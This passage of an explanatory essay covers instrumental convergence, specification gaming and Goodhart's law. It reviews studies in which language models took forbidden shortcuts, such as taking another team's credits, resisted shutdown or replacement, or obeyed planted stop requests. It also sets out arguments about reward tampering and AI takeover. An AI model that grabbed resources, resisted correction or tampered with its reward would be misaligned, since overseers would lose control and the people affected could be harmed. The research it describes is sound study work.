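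Bostrom's self-copying spacecraft is the best available answer to the point about pursuit. If one easy launch can bring in almost unlimited resources, pursuing them takes little more effort than pursuing a moderate amount. And a maximiser that had bought its gum might still use spare resources to check the purchase. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that costs will be low for a superintelligence assumes something about its desires. The objection has some force, but an agent that wanted only more digits of pi would count the launch as a cost only if it delayed the digits.

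### When agents would pursue power by default

In a 2025 paper, Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, and tries to work out exactly how much of the thesis holds. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. The agents are assumed to be maximisers with unknown goals. Each outcome is equally likely to be a favourite, every set of preferences is possible, and no agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that an agent's values for different outcomes are independent.

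Tarsney compares two positions, X and Y, using four notions of power.

| X gives more power than Y if … | How likely the agent is to choose X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | More likely than Y |
| X's range of lotteries extends beyond Y's in every direction | Certain |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and others | At least as likely as Y |
| X's range extends beyond a relabelled copy of Y's in every direction | More likely than Y |

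In the first row, an agent can do at X whatever it would have done at Y, and for some goals one of the extra lotteries is better. In the second row, X always offers a lottery slightly better than the best one at Y, so every such agent prefers X. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance of reaching X.

Survival usually satisfies the first definition, because a living agent can generally produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information satisfies at least a weaker version, since the agent can ignore it. This argument also avoids the Dreamland problem. Dreamland and the library can't be reached from each other, so neither position includes the other and the first two definitions don't rank them. Dreamland ranks higher only when relabelling is allowed.

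However, the first two definitions rarely apply, because most real choices involve trade-offs. Even buying a backup battery leaves the office agent with less money for paperclips. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two powers. It can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

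Suppose an agent values good outcomes at 1 and bad ones at 0. If it likes every outcome except one, it should rule that one out, which gives an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.83 for raising the probability of a favourite. If it likes only one outcome, it should raise that outcome's probability, which gives 0.5, compared with 0.33 for ruling out one of the others. Neither option is more powerful in a sense that lets us predict the agent's choice without knowing how many outcomes it likes.

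Absolute power, however, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no maximiser would prefer any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most of them would be tempted to try unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required them to sacrifice a great deal. In a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power, the thesis may be of little use for predicting their behaviour.

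An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person's power limits another's. Tarsney does not settle when this would give a power-seeking agent a reason to take power from others.

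## How often present AI systems take instrumental shortcuts

Researchers can give a language model an ordinary task and make a useful shortcut available, though no experiment can offer it near-absolute power. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models this way, and they took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

### Seven jobs with a shortcut

Each run places a model in a small simulated workplace with files, tools, logs and written policies. The prompt describes the job but not the shortcut, which the model has to find itself.

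| Job | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get a financial ledger through an audit | Draw on a restricted reserve |
| Keep a team's cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | Take credits from another team without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use a higher-priority account that belongs to someone else |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
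| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Interfere with the cost controls |
| Finish an analysis before its machine is retired | Interfere with the machine's retirement |
| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

Taking another team's credits is a small case of acquiring resources, and keeping the machine running is close to self-preservation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included some of the other shortcuts for comparison, and these may not fall under the instrumental convergence thesis. After each run, a program inspected the workplace to check whether the model had finished the job and whether it had taken the shortcut. The program found 84 cases, and the researchers added two more after reading the records.

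The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, MiniMax M2.7, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.6. Newer models have since superseded at least eight of them: the six from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Qwen and Kimi models.

Few of the ten models had rates near the 5.1% average. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, together accounting for 66.3% of all cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, and none of the other six exceeded 6.5%. Rates varied just as much between jobs, with the budget shortfall, the rollout and the retiring machine accounting for 73 of the 86 cases.

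*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) also found low rates. The researchers gave seven models 2,800 system-administration tasks and checked whether they acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. After correcting for an AI grader that flagged too much, they estimated rates of 0 to about 5% per model. When they explicitly told models to seek power, the grader caught every case, so it was probably not missing obvious ones.

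### Changing one condition at a time

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues wrote eight versions of each job, and every model attempted each version three times. That makes 210 runs per version.

| Version | Compared with | What the comparison tests | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | – | – | 4 |
| Someone is monitoring the model | Baseline | Observation | 6 |
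| The policy on the shortcut is vague | Baseline | Clarity of instructions | 14 |
| Success is critical | Baseline | Stakes | 4 |
| Success is critical and the model's existence is at risk | Success is critical | Threat to the model | 3 |
| The policy permits the shortcut | Baseline | Permission | 17 |
| The policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | The policy permits the shortcut | Usefulness | 1 |
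| The official route can't finish the job | Baseline | Necessity | 37 |

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Neither raising the stakes nor threatening the model's existence had any effect, though one would expect the threat to raise the rate if the models strongly wanted to survive.

The comparison between the two permitted versions is the most informative about instrumental convergence. When a policy forbids a shortcut, a model may avoid it out of obedience, however useful it is. Both of these versions permit the shortcut, and they differ only in whether it helps with the job. Models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so they were evidently not moving credits just because they had a tool for it.

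The headline rate also includes cases that broke no rule: 18 of the 86 came from versions that permitted the shortcut. Models took the shortcut in 17 of the 840 runs (2.0%) where the policy clearly forbade it and the official route was open.

When the official route was blocked, a model could still stop and report the problem. In one such run, GPT-5.5 did everything the budget policy allowed, was still 500 credits short, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 faced the same shortfall, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. In a small follow-up on the three worst jobs, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a more specific rule in the prompt and an approved way to report that the job was blocked.

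### A wish to survive or a habit of finishing

Suppose a model is told to stop halfway through a job but carries on. It might want to go on existing, or it might have a habit of finishing tasks because its training rewarded that. Its instructions might also be ambiguous, if nobody said whether the order to stop takes priority over the order to do the job. The record of the run would look the same in each case.

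This confound has changed how researchers interpret one well-known result. Earlier experiments reported that models often sabotaged shutdowns that interrupted their work on simple maths problems. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the exact wording of the prompt.

A model may also doubt that an order to stop is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by interrupting seven models at various points in recorded programming work. The models had a tool for checking whether the order came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

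Failures were far more common in a smaller set of runs without the checking tool. On one set of tasks, the rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from zero to 23.0% for Claude Fable 5. Doubt about the sender probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the instructions for the checking tool also told models exactly how to stop.

It can be reasonable for a model to doubt that a stop request is genuine. Biyani and colleagues also planted unauthorised stop requests in files that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, obeyed 26 of 32 planted ones, while Claude Fable 5 obeyed only one. A model can therefore show a low rate of shutdown resistance because it obeys stop requests whether or not they are authorised.

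Models sometimes fail even when the request is clearly genuine. In tests built from real developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed the request. Models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When told to stop because its budget was running out, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" first. An audit of the 86 cases in *Instrumental Choices* also suggests that models were trying to finish the task. AI reviewers judged that 83 were real shortcuts towards the assigned job, and in 78 of those the model itself linked the shortcut to the job. In 74 it had tried the official route first.

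### Inconsistent answers about being replaced

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little if it was trained to say no. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, instead looked for contradictions between a model's answers in two roles. They gave each model the test scores of an old AI system and a slightly better new one, then asked whether a company should switch, once with the model in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one.

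A consistent adviser would give the same recommendation in both roles. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old one, and switching when it plays the new one. Answering by coin toss would produce a rate of 25%. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models had rates above 40%. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. Most contradictions came when the new system was only slightly better, which left room to argue about the costs of switching.

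When the same models judged the two systems as outsiders, they mostly reached the same verdicts as when they played the new system. In the models with the highest rates, the verdicts given as the old system matched the outsider verdicts no more often than chance. The distortion therefore comes mainly from playing the system that faces replacement.

But a model that plays a role may argue for it without any wish to survive. Migliarini and colleagues tested three models with an added warning that whichever system lost would be shut down. The rate rose by 1.4 points in one model and fell in the other two. If the models wished to survive, the warning should have raised the rate more, although many of the original prompts already mentioned shutdown. The test also records only advice, and a low rate doesn't guarantee good advice. In a later test with real benchmark scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed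 to let almost any rival replace it, including weaker ones.

### Decisions about the agent itself

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a newer benchmark that records actions as well as words and includes more recent models. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person hands an agent a decision that affects the agent, such as whether to accept a shutdown or report its own mistake. The paper counts any attempt by the agent to stop, postpone or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it as self-preservation, whatever the agent's reason.

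Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those episodes the person never got the outcome they needed. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%. In 43% of its cases, Haiku handed the decision back to the person. The benchmark counts this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, though some employers would prefer that a model hand it back.

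These rates are much higher than those in *Instrumental Choices*, partly because the scenarios are harsher. The basic scenarios combine eight pressures, including permanent deletion and the absence of any reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is 64% here, 16.7% in *Instrumental Choices*, and about 1% or less in the main *ShutdownMod* tests, so no single figure describes its tendency to protect itself.

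Agents resisted most often, in 69% of episodes, when they had to decide whether to give up access or computing power. Their rate of resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision. Agents blocked the needed outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced deletion, compared with 12% when they faced restriction.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote pairs of scenarios in which the decision stays the same but the cost falls on someone or something else.

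| Decision | Rate of self-preservation in each version |
|---|---|
| Take a knowledge test honestly | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion; 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Delete itself and its memory | 54% if the memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes; 10% if it doesn't |
| Apply a rule for cutting services | 51% if the rule removes the agent; 64% if it removes an ordinary tool |

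The knowledge test is the clearest evidence that an agent's own fate can change its behaviour, because no unfinished job is at stake. The clinic's notes show that agents also resist deletion for other people's sake. The difference in the last pair could be due to chance, but agents were clearly willing to bend the rule for a tool other than themselves.

Different changes also affected how often agents gave each reason. When restriction replaced deletion, agents cited their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, but still cited the task in 12%. A reliable fallback for the work roughly halved the task cases and did not change the others. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but this pattern would be surprising if the stated reasons were meaningless.

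### From rates to the thesis

Rates like these depend heavily on how researchers find their scenarios. When Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, first built their tests at the UK AI Security Institute, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the tests until some appeared. They warn that this can mislead: if researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they had picked a scenario with an unusually high rate. The team tried to avoid this by adjusting the tests on randomly chosen combinations of conditions.

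They then varied 12 features of 11 test environments and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. If the thesis is right, six of the features should matter, such as whether the model has a goal, whether that goal conflicts with people's wishes and whether breaking the rules would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions to behave well. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well. Anyone would expect an instruction to behave well to matter, so this result is weaker evidence against the thesis than it may seem. More capable models were not more strategic overall, though they seemed more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's.

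A model that takes credits to finish a job is better evidence for the thesis than one that simply values survival. The two permitted versions in *Instrumental Choices* show that usefulness affects how often models take such shortcuts, which gives Thorstad's Goal Pursuit claim some small-scale support. It is less clear whether the models work out that a shortcut is useful or have learned in training to use whatever gets a job done.

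The evidence for convergence is thinner because the models' goals did not differ much. Most came from a prompt and concerned office work or programming. The results also don't support the claim that agents will seek power without limit. GLM-5.1 took exactly the 500 credits it was short of, as Sharadin's argument about moderate resources would suggest, but it had no way to gain anything like absolute power. Biyani and colleagues note that their tests also leave out goals a model might have acquired in training, and that such goals could make it resist shutdown more strongly. They suggest running the same tests on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

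## Where the three overlap and where they differ

A single event can fall under more than one of the three terms because each describes a different aspect of it. When GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team to keep its services running, it acquired a resource as a means to its goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. It also did its job in a way its employer didn't want, so one could call the same act specification gaming.

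| | Specification gaming | Goodhart's law | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it about? | A piece of behaviour | The relationship between a measure and a goal | Means that serve many different goals |
| Does it need a proxy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it need strong search? | No, though stronger search finds more loopholes | Mild selection is enough, but the worst failures need more | Enough to find the useful means |
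| Does it need planning over time? | No | No | Yes, because the means pay off later |
| Would a perfect reward function remove it? | Yes, except for tampering | Yes, if training were perfect too | No |

The last row needs some explanation. If the designers of the paperclip agent somehow wrote a reward function that matched their true objective exactly, it would have no loopholes. The agent could still tamper, without changing the function, by feeding it false observations or overwriting the result stored in the computer's memory. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 proposal for learning reward functions from people's feedback, treats loopholes as a problem that a better reward model could solve in principle. It treats tampering separately, because tampering bypasses or changes the reward model.

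Even when the measure and the goal are the same quantity, designers can train an agent on only a limited sample of situations, so its score on that sample is a proxy for its score everywhere else. Maier and colleagues call the gap between the two scores estimation error and treat it as a second source of misspecification. In one of their examples, which resembles the agent that filled the bin with staples, a program trained on photographs of insects among leaves fails when the background changes. A trained model can also fall short of its objective because it can't represent the best solution or because training stops before finding it.

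A perfect reward function wouldn't stop the agent from buying a backup battery either, since a battery helps with the true objective too.

### Krakovna and Kumar's mapping

In 2019 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to fit the ways an objective can go wrong into Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. Their post, *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, divides the route from what the designers want to what the system does into four steps.

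| Step | What can go wrong | Variant of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
| From the designers' wishes to the best objective their formal language allows | The language can't express the wishes exactly | Regressional |
| From that objective to the one the designers actually choose | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| From the chosen objective to running code | Tampering | Causal |
| From running code to behaviour | Failures of robustness, such as unsafe exploration | None assigned |

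The boat race illustrates the second row. Following the track was a local maximum of the reward, meaning that small changes of course would have lowered the score. Going in circles was the global maximum, but the designers hadn't planned the reward for that situation. With side effects, the intended behaviour gets the highest possible score, but so does a lot of other behaviour. If a robot's reward doesn't depend on whether a vase is intact, the robot can break the vase and score just as well.

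Tampering differs from both in what causes the reward to rise. In a small gridworld called Rocks and Diamonds, an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area. Normally, it gets more reward by pushing in more diamonds. If it rewrites the reward function to count rocks, that change raises its reward, while the number of diamonds in the goal area stays the same.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. For gaming and side effects, Krakovna and Kumar list ways of taking a proxy less literally, such as treating it as uncertain or penalizing large effects on the surroundings. For tampering, designers try to change the causal set-up so that the agent gains nothing by interfering.

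Krakovna and Kumar aren't sure where the regressional variant ends and the extremal one begins. A badly chosen formal language can be systematically wrong, which can also cause extremal failures. They also can't assign the adversarial variant to a single step, because an adversary can exploit a gap at almost any of them.

The mapping has no row for instrumental convergence, though one of its examples comes close. Krakovna and Kumar include the state of a shutdown button among the things an agent might tamper with. Disabling the button could raise a score without producing anything the designers want, which fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. But an agent with an accurate objective might also have a reason to disable the button, because it could then go on doing useful work, and a gap between the proxy and the true objective would not explain that.

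### Cases where one occurs without the others

Hiring can produce a Goodhart effect even when no applicant games the test by cheating or cramming. Suppose an employer tests a large pool of applicants whose ability is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Luck on the day adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, so an applicant who scores 80 has an expected ability of 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74.

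Scores and ability have a correlation of 0.89 across the whole pool but only 0.55 among the top 2% of scorers, so the test is a much poorer guide to the differences between the applicants the employer most wants to compare. The correlation can fall this way without anyone exploiting a loophole or following a plan. The employer still does far better by using the test than by hiring at random.

The boat in CoastRunners gamed its specification without pursuing instrumental goals such as storing up resources or protecting itself. Training only had to strengthen whatever steering earned points to produce this behavior.

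Specification gaming can occur without a Goodhart effect, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* traces all gaming to Goodhart's law and Maier and colleagues treat gaming as a manifestation of it. Many cases do fit the law. Maier and colleagues describe reasoning models that had to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess program once they judged the engine too strong. A recorded win is normally good evidence of good play, but it stopped being so when the models used these exploits.

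But suppose the designers of the paperclip agent mistype the target and reward a reading of 10 instead of 100. The agent keeps exactly ten good paperclips in the bin, which satisfies the literal specification and leaves the office short. The camera's count still matches the stock, but the objective was wrong from the start. If we stretched Goodhart's law to cover every wrong objective, it would no longer be a claim about measures that stop working.

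Instrumental goals can arise without any misspecification. An agent that runs a hospital's dialysis machines needs electricity and spare filters even if its final goal is exactly what people want, so it has reason to maintain a generator and stock parts. It also has some reason to stay on while a patient is connected.

Because its goal is perfect, though, the agent takes other people's needs into account. It gives up the generator if the intensive care unit needs it more, and it lets the doctors switch it off if they have good grounds. An agent with a perfect goal therefore still has instrumental goals, but the perfect goal limits what the agent will do to achieve them.

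### The photograph and the locked door

All three ideas apply if the agent at the bin covers its camera with a photograph and then protects the photograph. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* how a very capable agent might come to do this. When designers send a reward to show that they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

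The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a simpler version. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, and an agent reads the number through a camera. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the paper, so it then tries to control the camera's input.

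Putting up the photograph of 100 paperclips is likewise reward tampering, a form of specification gaming. It produces a causal Goodhart effect because the count no longer depends on the stock. Putting up the photograph is also an instrumental goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that reinforcement learning agents will often have reason to tamper, because tampering can raise the reward they observe.

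Covering the sensor is a convergent goal in a limited sense. An agent that cares only about a sensor's reading has a reason to cover it, whether the designers installed it to count paperclips or to check a greenhouse's temperature. An agent whose final goal was real paperclips would have no such reason, because putting a photograph of paperclips in front of the sensor wouldn't produce any.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed idealised agents that might have a device for choosing their own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that the device exists, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects per step without using it. Using the device is worth at least P per step, while leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the device by the time

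P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent will use the device by the time it is 67% sure that the device exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it will do so by the time it is 91% sure. Agents whose goal is to reach a particular state or to predict their observations would use the device too. The exception is an agent whose goal is to learn as much as possible about its environment, because false observations would interfere with its learning.

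Ring and Orseau then supposed that the environment could replace the agent's program with one that does the same thing at every step and always gets a reward of zero. They found that the best reward-seeking agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only goal was to preserve its own program. The device lets the agent always give itself the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only by being replaced. Their argument covers a special case in which the agent still receives true information about its surroundings and only one replacement program is possible.

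Suppose the agent at the bin gets a reward of 1 for every hour the photograph stays up. After each hour, there is some chance that a staff member takes the photograph down and switches the agent off for good.

| Chance of removal after each hour | Expected reward in a ten-hour day | Expected reward with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.56 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.96 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10.00 | 10,000 |

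If locking the door reduces the chance from 1% to 0.1%, the agent gains only 0.4 in a single day but 900 with no time limit. In the unlimited case, each further tenfold cut in the risk multiplies the total by ten. Cohen makes the same point in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, arguing that an agent could always spend more energy on a "fortress" for its sensors, and might do so even to guard against a comet. Such an agent could eventually leave people without enough energy to grow food.

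Guarding a camera isn't harmful in itself. While the agent was honest, it and the staff both wanted the camera safe. The photograph gave the staff a reason to interfere, so the agent's ordinary reason for guarding its equipment became a reason to keep them out.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. The agent must pursue its observed reward, plan far ahead and be able to test its hypotheses at little risk. A real system might not pursue its reward and so would not seek the photograph, though it might pursue something else that its designers didn't intend.

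### From a small error to a loss of control

Several writers have joined the three ideas into one argument for catastrophe. In the version by Maier and colleagues, it has roughly these premises:

1. Advanced AI systems will pursue goals that differ from what their developers want.
2. Strong optimisation will move the results far from what the developers want.
3. The systems will resist correction, because staying in operation and keeping their goals help with almost any goal.

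Few people would deny the first premise, since nobody can write down everything people care about and training never works perfectly. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, add that concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of basic physics. But the premise is nearly certain only if it means that there will be some difference, which may be small or may not matter.

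For the second premise, Maier and colleagues rely on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results about heavy-tailed errors. Developers can't express the true goal mathematically, so they can't measure how often their proxy makes extreme errors or know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default. But being unable to measure an error is no evidence that it is heavy-tailed. They have a better reason, which is that a proxy leaves out many things, and any of them could get worse as the score rises, like the cleaning in the restaurant.

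Kovarik and colleagues state an extreme version of the premise, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It holds that almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They don't take a position on whether it is true. Even if it is true, real systems might never optimise hard enough for it to matter.

A related post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, separates the claim that every misspecified goal has some dangerous level of optimisation from the claim that some single level is dangerous for every misspecified goal. Suppose one goal becomes dangerous at level 10, another at 1,000, another at a million, and so on without end. Then the first claim is true but the second is false. Someone running a system at level 100 would need to know whether its goal becomes dangerous by that level.

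Kovarik and colleagues also explain how the third premise could lead to disaster. An agent with a misspecified goal has reason to take apart the surroundings people need to survive, because almost anything can serve as raw material. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent. In their example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper, rub out the chalk, or damage its own cameras so it can't see the circle.

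Maier and colleagues argue that training itself favours resistance, because systems that keep running and are hard to modify tend to score higher. Developers can't simply add a rule against instrumental goals, because they would have to define those goals precisely, which is another specification problem, and training might not instil the rule anyway.

However, the hospital agent also has reasons to acquire resources, so misspecification doesn't create those reasons. It weakens the limits that a better goal would set. The third premise therefore requires a particular kind of wrong goal, one that gives too little weight to people. Alexander Turner's *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* says only that unaligned goals "tend to" lead to catastrophe through power-seeking, which allows for exceptions. For example, if the best policy under a reward function is to do nothing, the agent is useless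 to its designers but harmless.

Thorstad thinks the argument fails at this point. The argument from misalignment, as Thorstad calls it, has two premises: people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and such agents would be likely to pursue some things far enough to disempower humanity. An agent that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that is no reason to expect it to take over the world. Counting such agents as misaligned makes the first premise easy to accept but doesn't support the second.

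Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. An agent might see much less harm in some forms of human disempowerment than it should, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. Thorstad calls the second kind "rapid swamping".

Swamping depends on capability as well as on values. Suppose an agent's values assign a loss of a million points to the disempowerment of humanity and, by mistake, a gain of one point to each extra cup of green tea. If the agent can arrange only a thousand extra cups, it has no reason to harm anyone. If it could get a trillion cups by seizing the world's farmland, it would have a strong reason to do so. But if the value of extra tea levelled off at 500 points, no increase in capability would make the takeover worthwhile. A small error can therefore become catastrophic as the agent becomes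 more capable, but only if it keeps wanting more of whatever it overvalues.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will make such errors. Russell imagines a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs faster. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations.

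A good answer in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do after reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 detected that the article it had to summarise was missing and made up a summary anyway. But inventing a summary is far less serious than accepting the disempowerment of humanity, and Thorstad is right that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to that.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) grants that an advanced system may find something more effective than general power-seeking, but doubts Sharadin's claim that extreme resources are rarely better than moderate ones. It argues that they would be better for many open-ended goals. It concludes that people should at least take the takeover argument seriously, and that settling the matter would take extensive empirical evidence.

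Such evidence may be hard to get. Kovarik and colleagues argue that a mathematical model could test the whole chain only if it represented human extinction and let the agent take apart almost anything around it. Coast Runners doesn't meet these conditions, since the worst that can happen in it is a crashed boat. A model that met them would probably be too complicated to solve, and a direct experiment might require building the dangerous system. Kovarik and colleagues accept that researchers could study parts of the question separately.

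Maier and colleagues want to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent. This would address the second premise without solving the specification problem. But we can't know how large a safety margin to leave if we can't tell in advance where optimisation becomes dangerous.

### Faults to remove or features to manage

Even an agent with a perfect goal needs electricity and parts, so perhaps designers shouldn't treat instrumental goals as faults. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, defends this view with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be true for a certain end to come about. Nothing in the nature of bricks requires them to be in a house, but somebody who wants a house needs bricks or something similar. Similarly, an AI system with a long task and limited resources may have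 to obtain more, even if no designer told it to.

Fourie adds that some behaviour only resembles the pursuit of an instrumental goal and arises by accident, for example when an ordinary user request combines with one of the system's abilities in a way nobody foresaw. Fourie concludes that developers can't eliminate either kind as they would fix a bug, and should instead manage the system's ends, surroundings and possible actions so that the useful means are also acceptable.

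The hospital example supports this view, because the agent would let the generator run out of fuel if its designers removed every instrumental goal. But an agent needs only the instrumental goals that its final goal requires. Building a house doesn't take every brick in the city, and keeping an office bin stocked doesn't take a fortress. Managing an agent by limiting its possible actions also brings back the chalk circle problem.

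Designers can sometimes remove an instrumental goal. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. If the diagram is accurate and designers can break every such path, the agent won't have that goal, however capable it becomes. For example, an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function gains nothing by planning to replace that function with an easier one. It might still try to stop its users from updating the function, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering.

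Fourie's most concrete suggestion is to shorten the period over which a system plans. The Conversation article goes further and suggests a possible ban on agents that use large amounts of computing power to make long-range plans in surroundings they share with people. The table for the photograph shows why a shorter planning period could help. An agent that planned only ten hours ahead would gain almost nothing from a fortress. But it also wouldn't order paperclips that took two days to arrive, and it would still put up the photograph, which benefits it within the first hour.

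## What a homeostatic goal is

A homeostatic goal sets a level of each quantity that counts as enough, an idea that comes from physiology. Such a goal changes what an agent is trying to achieve, unlike a shorter planning period, which changes how far ahead the agent looks.

### Organisms and thermostats

In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Claude Bernard argued that animals can live freely in a changing world only because conditions inside their bodies stay fairly constant. The physiologist Walter Cannon later named this constancy homeostasis. *Homeostasis* (Billman, 2020) explains that Cannon chose the Greek word for "similar" over the word for "same" because these conditions vary within limits.

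Billman describes a feedback loop with four parts: the regulated variable, a sensor that measures it, a comparator that checks the reading against the set point, and an effector that corrects the difference. In a heated room, these are the temperature, the thermometer, the thermostat and the furnace. The body regulates blood pressure in a similar way. Receptors in the arteries measure it, brainstem cells process the signal, and nerves adjust the heart and blood vessels. Blood pressure equals the heart's output times the vessels' resistance, so if the resistance falls by 10%, the heart can restore the pressure by pumping about 11% more blood.

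The body regulates itself more flexibly than a thermostat does. During exercise, it raises its set point for blood pressure. It also adjusts in advance, as when a runner's heart speeds up before the starting gun. Some physiologists doubt that every stable quantity in the body has a set point, and *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes that blood calcium and glucose have them. Engineers don't need to settle that question, because they can choose a machine's set point.

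### Reward as a fall in drive

A thermostat only needs to switch the furnace on, but a hungry animal may have to learn a long series of actions to find food. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce their drive, the mismatch between their internal state and its ideal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned drive reduction into a reward that an agent can learn from.

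If hᵢ is the current level of quantity i and hᵢ\* is its set point, the drive in internal state H is

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants. With both equal to 2, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set points. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

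Suppose an animal has set points of 10 for food and 10 for water, and its current levels are 6 and 7. With n = m = 2, its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

| Food eaten | Food level afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
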